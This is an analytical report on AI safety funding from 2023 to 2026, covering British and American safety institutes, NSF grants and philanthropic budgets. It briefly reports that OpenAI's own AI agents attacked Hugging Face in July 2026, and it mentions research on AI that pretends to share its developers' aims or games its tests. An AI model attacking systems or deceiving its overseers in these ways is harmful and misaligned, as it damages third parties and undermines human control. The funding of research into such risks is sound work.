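The government had already announced the taskforce on 13 March 2023, in an update to its foreign and defence strategy. OpenAI released GPT-4 the next day, and FLI published its letter calling for a pause on 22 March. The warnings of that spring therefore came too late to prompt the taskforce, though ChatGPT could have prompted it. Ministers may have settled on the £100 million later, since they discussed AI in Cabinet in the week before they announced the sum.

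Ministers' stated reasons in April were mainly economic. The UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* cited forecasts that AI would raise global output by 7% over a decade and could triple British productivity growth. Ministers wanted Britain to have "sovereign" AI capabilities and planned to spend the money on infrastructure and on buying AI for public services, with the first pilots to start within six months. They mentioned safety often, but mostly as something businesses and the public would need before using AI widely. A narrow definition of AI safety would exclude much of what the £100 million was originally meant to buy.

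The taskforce's purpose changed within two months. On 18 June the government appointed the technology investor Ian Hogarth as chair and made safety research a key focus for the coming months, according to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. Hogarth called AI safety "under-resourced". In September ministers renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce. They explained in the UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023) that the new name was meant to stress its work on risks from the most advanced systems.

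Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google and the statement on extinction risk both fell between the April announcement and Hogarth's appointment. Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI, later conceded in the Communications and Digital Select Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) that the government had moved towards safety after its March policy paper on AI regulation. He attributed the change of tone to the work on the taskforce and an international summit. The spring's publicity may have contributed too, in which case it changed the use of money that ministers had already promised.

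### What ministers said moved them

In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), a paper from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the technology secretary Michelle Donelan called ChatGPT's release "a Sputnik moment for humanity", meaning that the speed of progress had surprised people. She wrote this six months after the £100 million announcement, in a paper presenting the new institute to the world, so it is better evidence of how the government wanted to explain itself than of what ministers thought in March.

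Matt Clifford, the prime minister's representative for the summit, gave a fuller explanation in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023) of 8 November. He said that an extraordinary rise in AI investment over the previous eighteen months had led to the interest from both the public and policymakers. He put the rumoured cost of training GPT-4 at $60 million and expected developers to invest between 10 and 100 times as much in models they would release in 2024. He added that nobody could predict what those models would be able to do. On this account, the growth of the technology led to both public attention and public funding.

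Lizzie Greenhalgh, an official, told the Communications and Digital Select Committee that insights from the AI Council, a panel of experts that advised the government, and from others had helped drive the taskforce's creation. The committee's chair had just mentioned Wendy Hall's earlier evidence that the council wrote to a minister in 2022. That letter could have predated ChatGPT, but the exchange doesn't include its date or contents. Greenhalgh also had a reason to be generous to the council, because the government had since disbanded it and some people had accused its members of missing the rise of large language models.

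### Advisers with ties to safety donors

People from donor-funded organisations did take part. The taskforce's advisory board included Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center, who had won a grant in FLI's 2015 competition. Safety donors had also supported three of the nine initial partners listed in techUK's *First progress report towards ambitions of the AI Safety Institute*: ARC Evals (the Alignment Research Center's testing team), Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety.

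Others also had influence. Three of the seven board members worked in national security, including the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Clifford was vice-chair, and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio was a member. Hogarth's known conflicts of interest involved companies, and he agreed to sell his personal holdings in firms that built foundation models or safety tools for them.

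The government announced the board in September, long after it had promised the £100 million. The board's members could influence how the taskforce spent the money and whether it continued, but their appointments are no evidence that safety donors caused the original decision to fund it. Earlier grants had helped less directly, by funding groups that already knew how to test AI models for dangerous abilities and that the taskforce could use at once.

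### The Bletchley summit

Representatives of 28 countries, including the United States and China, met at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023 and all agreed to a declaration on the risks of the most advanced AI. They also commissioned a scientific report, with Bengio leading the writing. In a separate session, a smaller group of governments and nine AI companies agreed that governments would help test the next generation of models before release.

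The summit cost DSIT £27.7 million in the 2023/24 financial year, according to DSIT's *Response* (2024) to a freedom of information request. This is one of the few British figures from this period for money spent rather than promised. It was a large amount for a two-day event, more than two-fifths of what the government later allotted the institute for a whole year. It is unclear whether the money came out of the original £100 million. A series on safety funding should probably list it separately, since little of it can have paid for research.

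### The British institute's budget

Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced the AI Safety Institute on 26 October, according to *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (2023), a letter from Donelan to a House of Lords committee. The institute took over the taskforce's safety research and testing. DSIT kept the taskforce's other tasks, which were to find uses for AI in public services and to strengthen British capabilities.

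Donelan's paper promised to keep funding at the taskforce's 2024/25 level each year for the rest of the decade, provided the institute could show it still needed the money. Camrose put the amount at about £65 million a year and the total at £400 million. Six years at that rate, from 2024/25 to 2029/30, come to £390 million, which fits his rounded total. A member of the Lords committee, who had thought the institute received £100 million a year, asked how much it had spent so far. Camrose didn't give a figure but offered to send a breakdown later.

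These statements also help show which years the original £100 million covered. The taskforce evidently had funding for 2024/25. If that £65 million was part of the £100 million, only £35 million was left for 2023/24. Counting £35 million (about $44 million) for 2023 instead of the full £100 million would cut the broad total for that year from about $248 million to about $167 million.

| Financial year | Amount | Kind of figure |
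|---|---|---|
| From 2023/24 | £100 million in all | Announcement for the taskforce, April 2023 |
| From 2024/25 | about £65 million a year | Camrose's estimate, November 2023 |
| 2025/26 | £66 million | Allocation, April 2025 |
| 2026/27 to 2029/30 | £60 million a year | Plan, October 2025 |

The institute continued under the Labour government elected in July 2024. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025) told a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected the focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Most of the early safety donors had dangers other than fraud and child abuse in mind, so the renaming makes it harder to say how much of the budget pays for AI safety in the narrow sense. The renaming did not reduce the budget. Two months later DSIT (2025)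 gave the institute £66 million for 2025/26, almost exactly the amount Camrose had described.

In October 2025 the UK government planned £240 million for the institute over four years in its *£55 billion R&D funding boost to unlock UK breakthroughs*. That is £60 million a year, 9% less than in 2025/26. With inflation at 2% a year, £60 million in 2029/30 would be worth about £55 million in 2025/26 prices, a sixth less than the institute had in 2025/26. DSIT (2025) described the plan as enough "to maintain current operations" and warned that its figures were a guide and might not match eventual spending.

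The £240 million, plus £65 million for 2024/25 and £66 million for 2025/26, comes to £371 million, or 93% of the £400 million that Camrose mentioned in 2023. That is a close match for a pledge in this field, though most of the money was still only planned in October 2026.

### The American institute

Vice President Kamala Harris announced the US AI Safety Institute in London on 1 November 2023, in the same speech as the foundations' $200 million pledge. The institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops measurements and technical standards. Congress first funded it the following March, when a spending bill included an initial $10 million, according to the Office of Senator Todd Young's *Young, Colleagues Lead Effort to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024). The bill covered the 2024 fiscal year, which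 had begun the previous October.

The law let NIST use up to $10 million a year for the institute, according to a coalition letter published by the advocacy group Public Knowledge (2025). That money would come out of NIST's overall budget, which Congress had cut by more than 10% in the same fiscal year and kept at the lower level through 2025. The coalition urged Congress to grant NIST's request for another $47.7 million for AI research, standards and testing.

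In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave more weight to American competitiveness. Its budget stayed the same. Congress gave NIST $55 million for AI in the 2026 fiscal year, including $10 million for the centre, according to an April 2026 letter from another advocacy group, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). That $10 million is about 0.5% of NIST's $1.85 billion budget and roughly an eighth of what Britain gave its own institute in 2025/26.

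Even after receiving an appropriation, an agency may not have spent the money. *Budget Updates and Discussion* (Szakal, 2026), a March presentation by a NIST official, noted that the executive branch was still reviewing the agency's 2026 spending plan about halfway through the fiscal year.

In early October 2026, after the incidents of that summer, President Trump named the head of a new Super Intelligence Force. No budget for the force had become public by 7 October, so there is no reason yet to add anything to the American total. The force could still start work with staff and money borrowed from existing departments, as new federal bodies can.

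### Institutes in other countries

Most of the other institutes date from 2024, after the Bletchley summit had given governments an example to follow:

| Body | Founded | Budget figure |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | January 2024 | reportedly €46.5 million to start |
| Japan's AI Safety Institute | February 2024 | — |
| Singapore's AI Safety Institute | May 2024 | S$50 million for its parent centre, from 2022 |
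| Canada's AI Safety Institute | November 2024 | C$50 million over five years |
| South Korea's AI Safety Institute | November 2024 | — |

The figures are hard to compare. The EU AI Office enforces parts of the European Union's AI law as well as studying risks, so its budget covers much more than testing. Japan and South Korea placed their institutes inside existing public agencies, so their costs are difficult to separate from those of the agencies. Singapore gave the role to a research centre it had set up in June 2022 to work on trust in digital technology. It had therefore decided to spend the S$50 million before ChatGPT was released and before the centre became its safety institute.

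In its April 2024 federal budget, Canada promised C$50 million for a safety institute, about 2% of a C$2.4 billion package that was mostly for computing power and the AI industry. At C$10 million a year, the institute's budget was even smaller than its American counterpart's.

In the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023) of 13 December, Donelan claimed that Britain was investing more in AI safety than any other nation. She also said people in Brussels had told her that the EU's office would take two to three years to be fully functional. The published budgets support her claim about investment, even if much of the original £100 million was for other purposes.

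### The National Science Foundation's programme

On 27 February 2023, 89 days after ChatGPT's release, the US National Science Foundation (NSF) invited universities and other nonprofit institutions to apply for $20 million in grants for AI safety research. Open Philanthropy supplied a quarter of the money. The programme looks like a quick response to ChatGPT if judged only by its date.

ChatGPT almost certainly did not prompt the NSF programme. *$20 million in NSF grants for safety research*, a post on the technical AI safety website Alignment Forum, welcomed the programme as the result of "a year of negotiation" and called Open Philanthropy's support essential. A year of talks would have begun around February 2022, nine months before ChatGPT's release. "A year" may be approximate, and the post doesn't identify the negotiators or the date of the final agreement. But the talks could have started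 after the release only if they had taken less than three months, including the time NSF needed to write and approve a detailed call for proposals. ChatGPT might still have made the last approvals easier.

The post's account also suggests that private money helped bring in public money. Open Philanthropy made its $5 million grant under its programme on risks from advanced AI, and NSF put in the other $15 million. NSF might have paid for some similar research anyway, so the grant attracted at most $15 million.

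NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) called for research on keeping AI systems reliable in extreme situations, detecting unexpected behaviour, and examining models' internal workings to find faults that ordinary tests would miss. Applicants had to support their safety claims with experiments or mathematical proof. NSF excluded work that made systems safer only by making them more accurate, and work on defending them against attackers. These rules addressed Open Philanthropy's worry after the 2015 grants that researchers would relabel their existing projects as safety research.

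NSF planned two rounds of $10 million each. Each round would fund up to five projects with budgets of at most $800,000 and up to four with budgets of at most $1.5 million, for a maximum of $10 million. NSF later announced awards of $10.9 million, apparently for the first round alone. If so, the programme ran slightly over its budget for that year, and the awards should be compared with the $10 million planned for that round rather than the full $20 million.

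### The Alignment Project

The British institute also makes grants to outside researchers. After it was renamed, it opened a £5 million Challenge Fund. The UK government said the fund would pay up to £200,000 per project for work on preventing misuse of AI and protecting critical systems from failure.

In July 2025 the institute started a larger programme, the Alignment Project, with £15 million for research on making AI systems do what people intend. The money came from the institute and partners including Canada's safety institute, Anthropic, Amazon's cloud computing business and Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy of Eric and Wendy Schmidt. By February 2026 the project had more than £27 million. OpenAI contributed $7.5 million (£5.6 million), nearly half of the increase.

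Only part of the £27 million is therefore British public money. The project started more than two years after the alarm of spring 2023 and reached £27 million several months before the incidents of summer 2026, so neither peak explains its growth well. A plausible reason for the growth is that the institute set up in 2023 was by then established, with its own researchers, and gave other funders a convenient way to make grants.

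### Which budgets lasted

Alarm about AI faded from the front pages after spring 2023, but coverage of AI stayed above its earlier level. In Shen's count of Wall Street Journal articles, the share that linked AI with words for risk was still rising in 2025. Over the same period, the British institute's yearly budget stayed at about £65 million and the American institute's at $10 million. Governments appear to have fixed these amounts when they set up the institutes and barely changed them as the subject became more prominent.

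The British and American institutes' budgets both continued after the politicians who created them left office. Britain has planned its institute's funding until March 2030, while Congress decides the American institute's funding each year. NSF's programme was temporary from the start. It accepted its last proposals in January 2024, but the larger grants could run for four years, so some researchers may still be spending the money. NSF and Open Philanthropy began discussing that funding before ChatGPT was released.

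## 2024 to June 2026: private budgets multiply

The largest increases in philanthropic giving to AI safety came two to three years after ChatGPT's release. The main funders together gave about $80 million in 2023. Open Philanthropy alone committed $168 million in 2024 and, under its new name, Coefficient Giving, $351 million in 2025. By May 2026 it expected to give about $1 billion to AI work that year.

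### Why giving doubled in 2025

Technical research accounted for most of the 2025 increase. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), by Alexander Berger, reports technical research grants of $46 million in 2024 and $157 million in 2025. (McAleese's estimate of Open Philanthropy's total AI safety giving in 2023 is, by coincidence, also $46 million.) If these grants are part of the larger totals, technical research accounted for $111 million of the $183 million increase.

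Berger attributes the growth to progress in AI. In early 2025 his technical team concluded that more capable models had made safety experiments more useful. The field had previously lacked promising lines of research, but now it mainly lacked money and people. The team published a detailed request for proposals, simplified its approval process and made more than 200 grants that year.

One of the largest grants went to Redwood Research, which Coefficient awarded $36.6 million in November 2025, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. The money was for research on controlling AI systems that might not share their developers' aims, and on models that only pretend to share them. The following summer, OpenAI brought in Redwood to help investigate an attack by OpenAI's own AI agents. The grant came eight months before that attack, so it was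 not a response to it.

### Plans for 2026, fund by fund

Manifund's July 2026 bulletin of safety funders gives these estimates for the five largest:

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1,000 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million |
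| SFF | $35 million | $30 million |
| Total | $525 million | $1,730 million |

Smaller funders add roughly $30 million in 2025 and $50 million in 2026. On these figures, total giving would more than triple from 2025 to 2026. Many of the figures are best guesses, but the large increase doesn't depend on the weakest ones. If only Coefficient reached its 2026 figure and every other funder gave the same amount as in 2025, the total would still more than double, to $1,125 million.

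Longview advises wealthy donors and runs its own funds. According to its website, the total it had directed to reducing AI risk since 2018 rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June 2026. Manifund estimated Longview's total for 2026 by doubling that $177 million increase. The second half of the year may not match the first, since one or two rich clients can supply much of a half-year's total.

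The starting figure of $89 million is also doubtful. Longview directed over $60 million in 2025, more than twice its 2024 total, so the two years may have totaled almost $90 million. That would leave next to nothing for 2018 to 2023. Either much of the recent money went to other causes, or the $89 million was out of date and some of the $177 million belongs to 2025. Longview's fundraising post, *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*, reports over $50 million for 2025, including its work on nuclear weapons. Its homepage, *Bold philanthropy for a flourishing future*, showed no running total in August 2026. Longview's growth is easier to confirm. Its job advertisement *US AI Policy Grantmaker*, with a deadline of 11 June, says it was "rapidly scaling" its grantmaking.

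Macroscopic is a Swiss nonprofit that works on AI misuse, cooperation between AI systems and the welfare of AI systems. EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures* also puts its 2025 grants at around $30 million. But the $100 million for 2026 is a ceiling, which Macroscopic Ventures describes as "up to $100M annually" in grants and investments. Some of that pays for animal welfare and work on fanatical ideologies. Its spending on AI safety could therefore rise much less than the table suggests.

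Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) planned to give between $20 million and $40 million in 2026, and Manifund used the midpoint, $30 million, as its estimate. SFF's giving jumped in 2023 and then stayed at about the same level, while Coefficient's giving multiplied.

Some money may appear in two rows, because these funders also support one another. In October 2024 Open Philanthropy gave Longview almost $16 million in general support. Any part of this that Longview passed on to other organisations, rather than spending on its own staff and offices, would appear under both names. Manifund doesn't expect such overlaps to change the overall picture much.

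### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation was the only large newcomer. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the foundation received a 26% stake in the for-profit company, according to the radio station WHBL. Each $100 billion in the company's value therefore adds $26 billion to the foundation's assets on paper.

The foundation promised $25 billion that month for curing diseases and for "AI resilience", its term for preparing society for the problems that advanced AI creates. It set no time frame (Beaty, 2026, *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs*). On 24 March 2026 its chair expected it to invest at least $1 billion over the next year in life sciences, jobs and the economy, AI resilience, and community programmes (Taylor, 2026, *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*). At $1 billion a year, the foundation would take 25 years to spend the $25 billion.

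Taylor did not divide the $1 billion among the four areas. Manifund based its estimate of $250 million for AI safety on the $1 billion plan and $130 million in grants that the foundation had announced by July. The estimate equals the quarter that AI resilience would receive from an even split. But resilience initially covered three subjects, which were the effects of AI on children, protection against biological threats, and the safety of AI models. An equal share for model safety would be about $83 million. Taylor's year also runs to March 2027, so some of the money may go out after 2026.

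The OpenAI Foundation made jobs an early priority. WHBL describes a commitment to labour-market research and help for displaced workers as the foundation's first of its kind. The foundation's *Economic Futures in the Age of AI* calls for better statistics on employment, wages and how firms reorganise around AI. This work may be valuable, but it is not safety funding under the definition McAleese used. The foundation also had few staff for the sums involved. Manifund counted two people working on AI safety grants, and the foundation later advertised more than 20 posts across its programmes.

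### Few new donors

Manifund concluded that the big funders, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, had long been in the field. AI's growing prominence had not yet brought much safety money from newcomers. Coefficient's staff had been following AI risk since before 2015, SFF's main donor had been giving since before 2014, and Longview and Macroscopic both predate ChatGPT by several years.

This is good evidence about organisations but weaker evidence about the donors behind them. Longview passes on its clients' money and seldom names the clients, so money from a billionaire who began to worry about AI in 2023 and hired Longview in 2025 would appear in the table under an old funder. Longview described many of the donors it had worked with over the previous year as already persuaded of the risks, but that gives little indication of when they were persuaded. Coefficient also directed more than $200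 million in 2025 from donors other than Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation. That was more than twice the 2024 amount, though it covered all of Coefficient's causes, including malaria and housing.

Older foundations with no history in AI safety were also starting to fund work on AI, mostly with other aims. A coalition called Humanity AI planned to spend more than $500 million over five years on democracy, education, labour, the arts and security, according to MacArthur Foundation's *$10 Million to Advance AI by and for People*. The Hewlett Foundation (2026) came closer to AI safety with a $100 million initiative on technology and security. It had announced $10 million in exploratory grants in February 2026, including some to Stanford's Hoover Institution and to a national security institute at Vanderbilt University. As with the foundations' $200 million pledge of 2023, only a small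 and unknown part of this money counts as safety funding.

### When Coefficient set its 2026 budget

Coefficient accounts for more than half of the 2026 total, so whether the summer's incidents caused the surge depends largely on when it decided to give more. Berger wrote in his letter of 12 March that nearly all its funds had higher budgets for 2026 and that Good Ventures was "eager to accelerate their giving". He added that AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026, because some of his teams might spend the year helping to start organisations that could absorb large sums in 2027 and 2028.

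Two months later the outlook was much bolder. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Muehlhauser (2026) expected Coefficient to move "in the neighborhood of $1 billion" from Good Ventures to AI work during the year. Luke Muehlhauser, who leads one of Coefficient's AI teams, wrote the post to recruit staff before a deadline of 24 May, so the forecast was public at least six weeks before OpenAI's agents attacked the software platform Hugging Face in July. In September, Coefficient's forecast was hardly different, at over $1 billion.

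Muehlhauser's forecast counted only Good Ventures' money for AI, while the September forecast covers technical safety, security and field-building and isn't limited to one donor. That difference could hide some increase after July. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August, about a third of the year's expected total. The incidents may have affected when it made some grants, but they can't explain a plan that its staff had already published.

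An earlier event might have raised the figure between March and May. Muehlhauser's post opens with Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced in April that could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system. He also mentions that many employees of leading AI companies expected AI research to be fully automated within a year or two. Mythos made news, but it was also direct evidence, for a specialist grantmaker, of what the models could do.

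Berger describes a similar change of mind in his letter. He had worked mainly on global health and had doubted that AI risk was as important as his colleagues thought. He half expected progress to slow each year, but it continued. By March 2026 he thought that people who expected very powerful AI soon had predicted events much better than he had. He cited new models, AI systems that wrote substantial amounts of software, and measurements of the length of tasks AI could complete. In the September announcement, Coefficient's head of AI safety and biosecurity grants gives much the same reasons and adds the AI companies' revenue growth. These are the funders' own explanations, from posts partly meant to attract applicants, but the explanations agree with each other and with the reason Berger gave for the 2025 increase.

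### Why the money took so long

A shortage of grantmakers delayed the increase. Muehlhauser estimated that a new grantmaker would move more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly over $100 million. He wrote that if Coefficient hired one fewer person, the money would usually sit in an account for another year. Berger had made a similar complaint about 2023. A funder short of grantmakers may become more willing to give soon after a peak of attention but still take two years to recruit and train people to spend the money. The long lag after ChatGPT therefore does not prove that ChatGPT had no effect.

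One commenter on Muehlhauser's post doubted that staff were the real limit. He had sometimes evaluated applications for SFF, which hires people for a month or two and has them allocate millions of dollars. He named five established organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million, and asked why Coefficient did not simply give them the money.

Muehlhauser replied that some organisations wanted money from other sources to avoid depending on Coefficient. Others could put more money to good use, but not enough to meet Coefficient's standard, or were waiting for a review. His teams also spent much of their time identifying gaps in the field and recruiting founders to fill them, which takes far longer than judging applications. His answer suggests that the shortage resulted partly from how Coefficient chose to work. It had closed one public call for proposals to free staff for this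 approach.

Coefficient sped up the process in spring 2026, again before the July incidents. A typical grant then needed active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Coefficient also began to make larger grants, and by September most of its catastrophic-risk grants above $20 million dated from that year.

### Where the wealth came from

Moskovitz and Tuna's Facebook fortune paid for most of the $7 billion that Coefficient had given to all causes by September 2026, according to *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026). The couple had also moved their stake in Anthropic, worth roughly $500 million, to a nonprofit vehicle, according to Forbes India. At that value, selling the whole stake would pay for about half of Coefficient's expected AI grants in 2026. Macroscopic had also invested in Anthropic's first two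 funding rounds, the first while Macroscopic was still called the Center for Emerging Risk Research. The growth of that investment may help explain Macroscopic's larger budget.

Much more money might follow. In January 2026 Anthropic's founders pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. The pledge did not commit them to fund AI safety, and most of their wealth was in shares of Anthropic, which had not yet listed on a stock exchange. In May Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that the OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic's founders and Anthropic's employees together held about $370 billion intended for philanthropy. If they gave away 10% a year, they would give $37 billion. A twentieth of that, $1.85 billion, would exceed the 2026 total in Manifund's table.

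Coefficient began to spend more before any of this money arrived. It expected new donors in 2026 and wanted organisations to be ready for them, since a research group needs time to hire people and make plans. Its usual assumption about diminishing returns also favours spending early. Under that assumption, if yearly funding for a field is $1 billion now and will be $4 billion in three years, a dollar spent now does four times as much good as a dollar spent then. By contrast, Musk's gift in 2015 had given the organisation, then called Open Philanthropy, a reason to wait.

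For the same reasons, Coefficient also increased its giving to causes unrelated to AI. In December 2025 it committed $175 million for 2026 to the health charities that GiveWell recommends. Around the middle of 2026, GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* announced that Coefficient had raised this to $1 billion. In a passage quoted in *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, Coefficient called the increase a one-off surge and attributed it mainly to its expectations of future giving from Good Ventures and others. Donors who were growing richer, or expected others to, would spend more on both AI safety and malaria, while alarm about AI is a poor explanation for the malaria spending.

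Smith's article puts Coefficient's giving for 2026 at $2 billion. That looks low, because GiveWell's $1 billion, more than $1 billion for AI and over $150 million for biosecurity together already exceed it, without counting animal welfare or housing. The article may count money when it is paid out, whereas Coefficient's AI figures count commitments.

TNW concludes that if the groups that examine AI companies depend on donors who own shares in those companies, a fall in the share price would cut the budget for outside scrutiny. In 2025 and early 2026 this was mostly a future danger, because the Facebook fortune was still the largest source of grant money. But hopes for AI wealth had already encouraged Coefficient to spend faster, so the value of AI companies was affecting safety budgets before their shareholders had donated much.

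### Funds that shrank or closed

Not every fund grew. The Long-Term Future Fund had made more than 820 grants since 2017, totalling just under $35 million, but it stopped publishing updates after early 2024. In April 2026 it was looking for new managers, and in August it announced it would close. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* explains that other funders now covered much of its work and that its part-time managers considered their other projects more valuable. Grants to individuals, companies and groups working near politics had also created legal difficulties for its parent charity.

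About $3.7 million remained. The managers planned to give three-quarters of it to existing applicants and similar projects, mostly through Lightcone Commons, a new scheme that uses SFF's method and has money from Tallinn and Moskovitz. The other quarter went to a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, which started with about $1 million and focuses on grants below $150,000.

Longview Philanthropy also closed its fund for ordinary donors. *Emerging Challenges Fund* reports that more than 2,000 people had contributed since August 2022 and that the fund had granted over $3.5 million. That is less than $1 million a year for all the dangers it covered, during four years when AI was constantly in the news. Some small donors may have given directly to research groups instead, but the two funds best suited to them received far less than a few rich people gave.

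## July to December 2026: alarm over AI and the money pledged since

Alarm over AI began in July 2026, two months after Coefficient Giving's forecast of about $1 billion for AI work that year became public. Most grant programmes announced from July onwards came from funders who had already decided to give more. Public alarm may have had a larger effect on election donations, which the AI industry's main campaign network stopped attracting.

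### The attention peak

On 16 July the software platform Hugging Face disclosed an attack. Four days later OpenAI found that a swarm of its own AI agents had probably carried it out, according to the company's technical report of August 2026. A letter from AI company employees followed on 28 July. *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026) describes a series of alarming company announcements between July and late October, and notes that critics blamed many of the incidents on the companies' own security lapses.

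Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September drew even more attention. Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives". His post on X had over 110 million views by the time Axios published *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* that month. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly backed him. Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within ten years above 10% and said Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. Well-known AI researchers had given similar odds for years, but millions of people were now hearing them for the first time.

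The count of views can't be compared with the newspaper series for earlier peaks, since one person may account for several views. Polling better shows how much the public's priorities changed. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, quotes the pollster David Shor as saying that AI's salience had increased as much in one week of September as in the previous year. That year included July and August, so the Hugging Face disclosure raised salience no more than that week did, unless salience fell at other times.

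Even after the September jump, AI ranked only 22nd of 39 issues, about level with crime. Its importance had already been rising before then. AI had ranked 29th in Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026), a presentation by Shor's firm that draws on online surveys from December 2025 to March 2026. Over the year before that presentation, it had risen in importance more than any other issue. By spring, Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* described it as a bigger election issue than guns, climate change or abortion.

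The rankings don't show whether voters who moved AI up the list feared job losses or a threat to humanity's survival. Blue Rose Research reports the rank without the wording of the question, and most of its other questions about AI are about work. For example, 79% of respondents worried that the government had no plan to protect workers from job losses caused by AI. In September Shor reported that 80% of voters thought widespread job losses from AI were likely within five to ten years, while 64% thought it likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival.

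Politicians responded quickly. Nate Soares of MIRI had arranged to meet one member of Congress in Washington, but about six came with urgent questions, according to a magazine report that thezvi quotes. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on superintelligence.

### Grants and programmes since July

| Programme | Date | Payer | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightcone Commons, first round | online by 24 July | several donors, including Tallinn and Moskovitz | about $20 million |
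| Tinker research credits | 24 August | Thinking Machines | up to $50,000 per grant |
| Mathematical AI Safety Institute | September | Coefficient Giving | $10 million to start |
| Project Tailwind | September | Coefficient Giving | up to $2 million to develop an idea, up to $20 million to build an organisation |
| Call on middle powers | deadline 23 October | Astralis Foundation, with Macroscopic Ventures | about $10 million |

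Only three of these programmes have a stated total, and together they come to $40 million, about 2% of the $1.73 billion that Manifund expected the five largest funders to give in 2026. Project Tailwind could be much larger. Coefficient has set only the size of each award, and ten grants at the usual upper limit would total $200 million. Adding the programmes to the funders' yearly budgets would count money twice, because the two September items come out of Coefficient's budget and Macroscopic had planned its own larger budget before July.

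Lightcone Commons is the funding effort least likely to have been prompted by the July incident. It was online four days after OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents, and its organiser already expected to have the money for a first round. The announcement, *Lightcone Commons*, describes a software platform where people recruited for their good track records recommend grants. Anyone who gives away at least $100,000 a year can join as a funder and keeps control of their own money. The recommenders receive 2% of the sums they recommend and the platform charges 3%, which would come to $400,000 and $600,000 on a $20 million round. The organiser hoped to run a round every three months.

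Manifund's *grantmaking.ai* describes a smaller and even earlier round of $1 million for projects that reduce existential risk from AI, in grants of $5,000 to $50,000. Applications for priority review closed on 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

Thinking Machines, which trains its own AI models, offered researchers computing credits for Tinker, its service for adapting models, instead of cash. Its *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) links the offer to the recent release of Inkling and Inkling-Small, two open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The suggested projects include safeguards that survive such modification and ways to detect a model that games its tests. Some of this work is relevant to the summer's incidents, but releasing open models gave the company its own reason to fund it.

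Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* calls for people to start organisations. It argues that any industry whose failures can cause serious harm needs a safety ecosystem, and compares AI with aviation, medicine and finance, which have accident investigators, drug regulators and independent auditors. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, exceptional teams with a strong record could receive more than $20 million.

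Coefficient Giving's staff were already recruiting founders in the spring. The alarm in September made it a good time to advertise because many employees of AI companies were reconsidering their work, and Coefficient thought they were among the people who could do more good by starting their own projects.

The grant to Jacob Tsimerman, a winner of the Fields Medal in mathematics, is the one most likely to have been decided after July. Coefficient Giving approved it 12 days after the first conversation and said in its September announcement that the approval was recent. If "recent" means within about two months, the conversation took place after the Hugging Face attack. But the alarm may not have prompted the grant. AI systems were making rapid progress in mathematics at the time, and Astral Codex Ten recommended the institute to mathematicians who wondered what was left for them to do.

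Tsimerman's institute aimed to hire 10 to 30 mathematicians by January 2027 and to grow to 30 to 100 by September 2027. The first $10 million comes to about $333,000 per person for 30 people, so the larger plan would need more money. Coefficient had simplified its approval process in the spring, which probably helped it decide so quickly.

The call on middle powers concerns countries such as Britain, France, Japan and South Korea, which don't lead in AI but contribute to the chip supply chain, host researchers and could help verify agreements between the United States and China. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* offers most applicants between $100,000 and $2 million. It opens by arguing that companies will probably build AI systems able to automate AI research within a decade, and perhaps much sooner, citing forecasts and measurements of AI progress, including some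 from early 2026. Astralis expected to reach final decisions within eight weeks of an application, so people who applied on the last day might not hear until mid-December.

In March, Julian Hazell, who helped draft that call, estimated in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (2026) that 30 to 60 people worldwide directed hundreds of millions of dollars a year to AI safety, and he expected the total to pass $1 billion soon. In May, Muehlhauser claimed in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that dozens of philanthropists hoped to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance over the next several years, through gifts and investments. On 9 July, a week before the first disclosure, Alexander Berger of Coefficient took part in a public debate on how Silicon Valley should spend its new wealth, according to Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI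 money?*.

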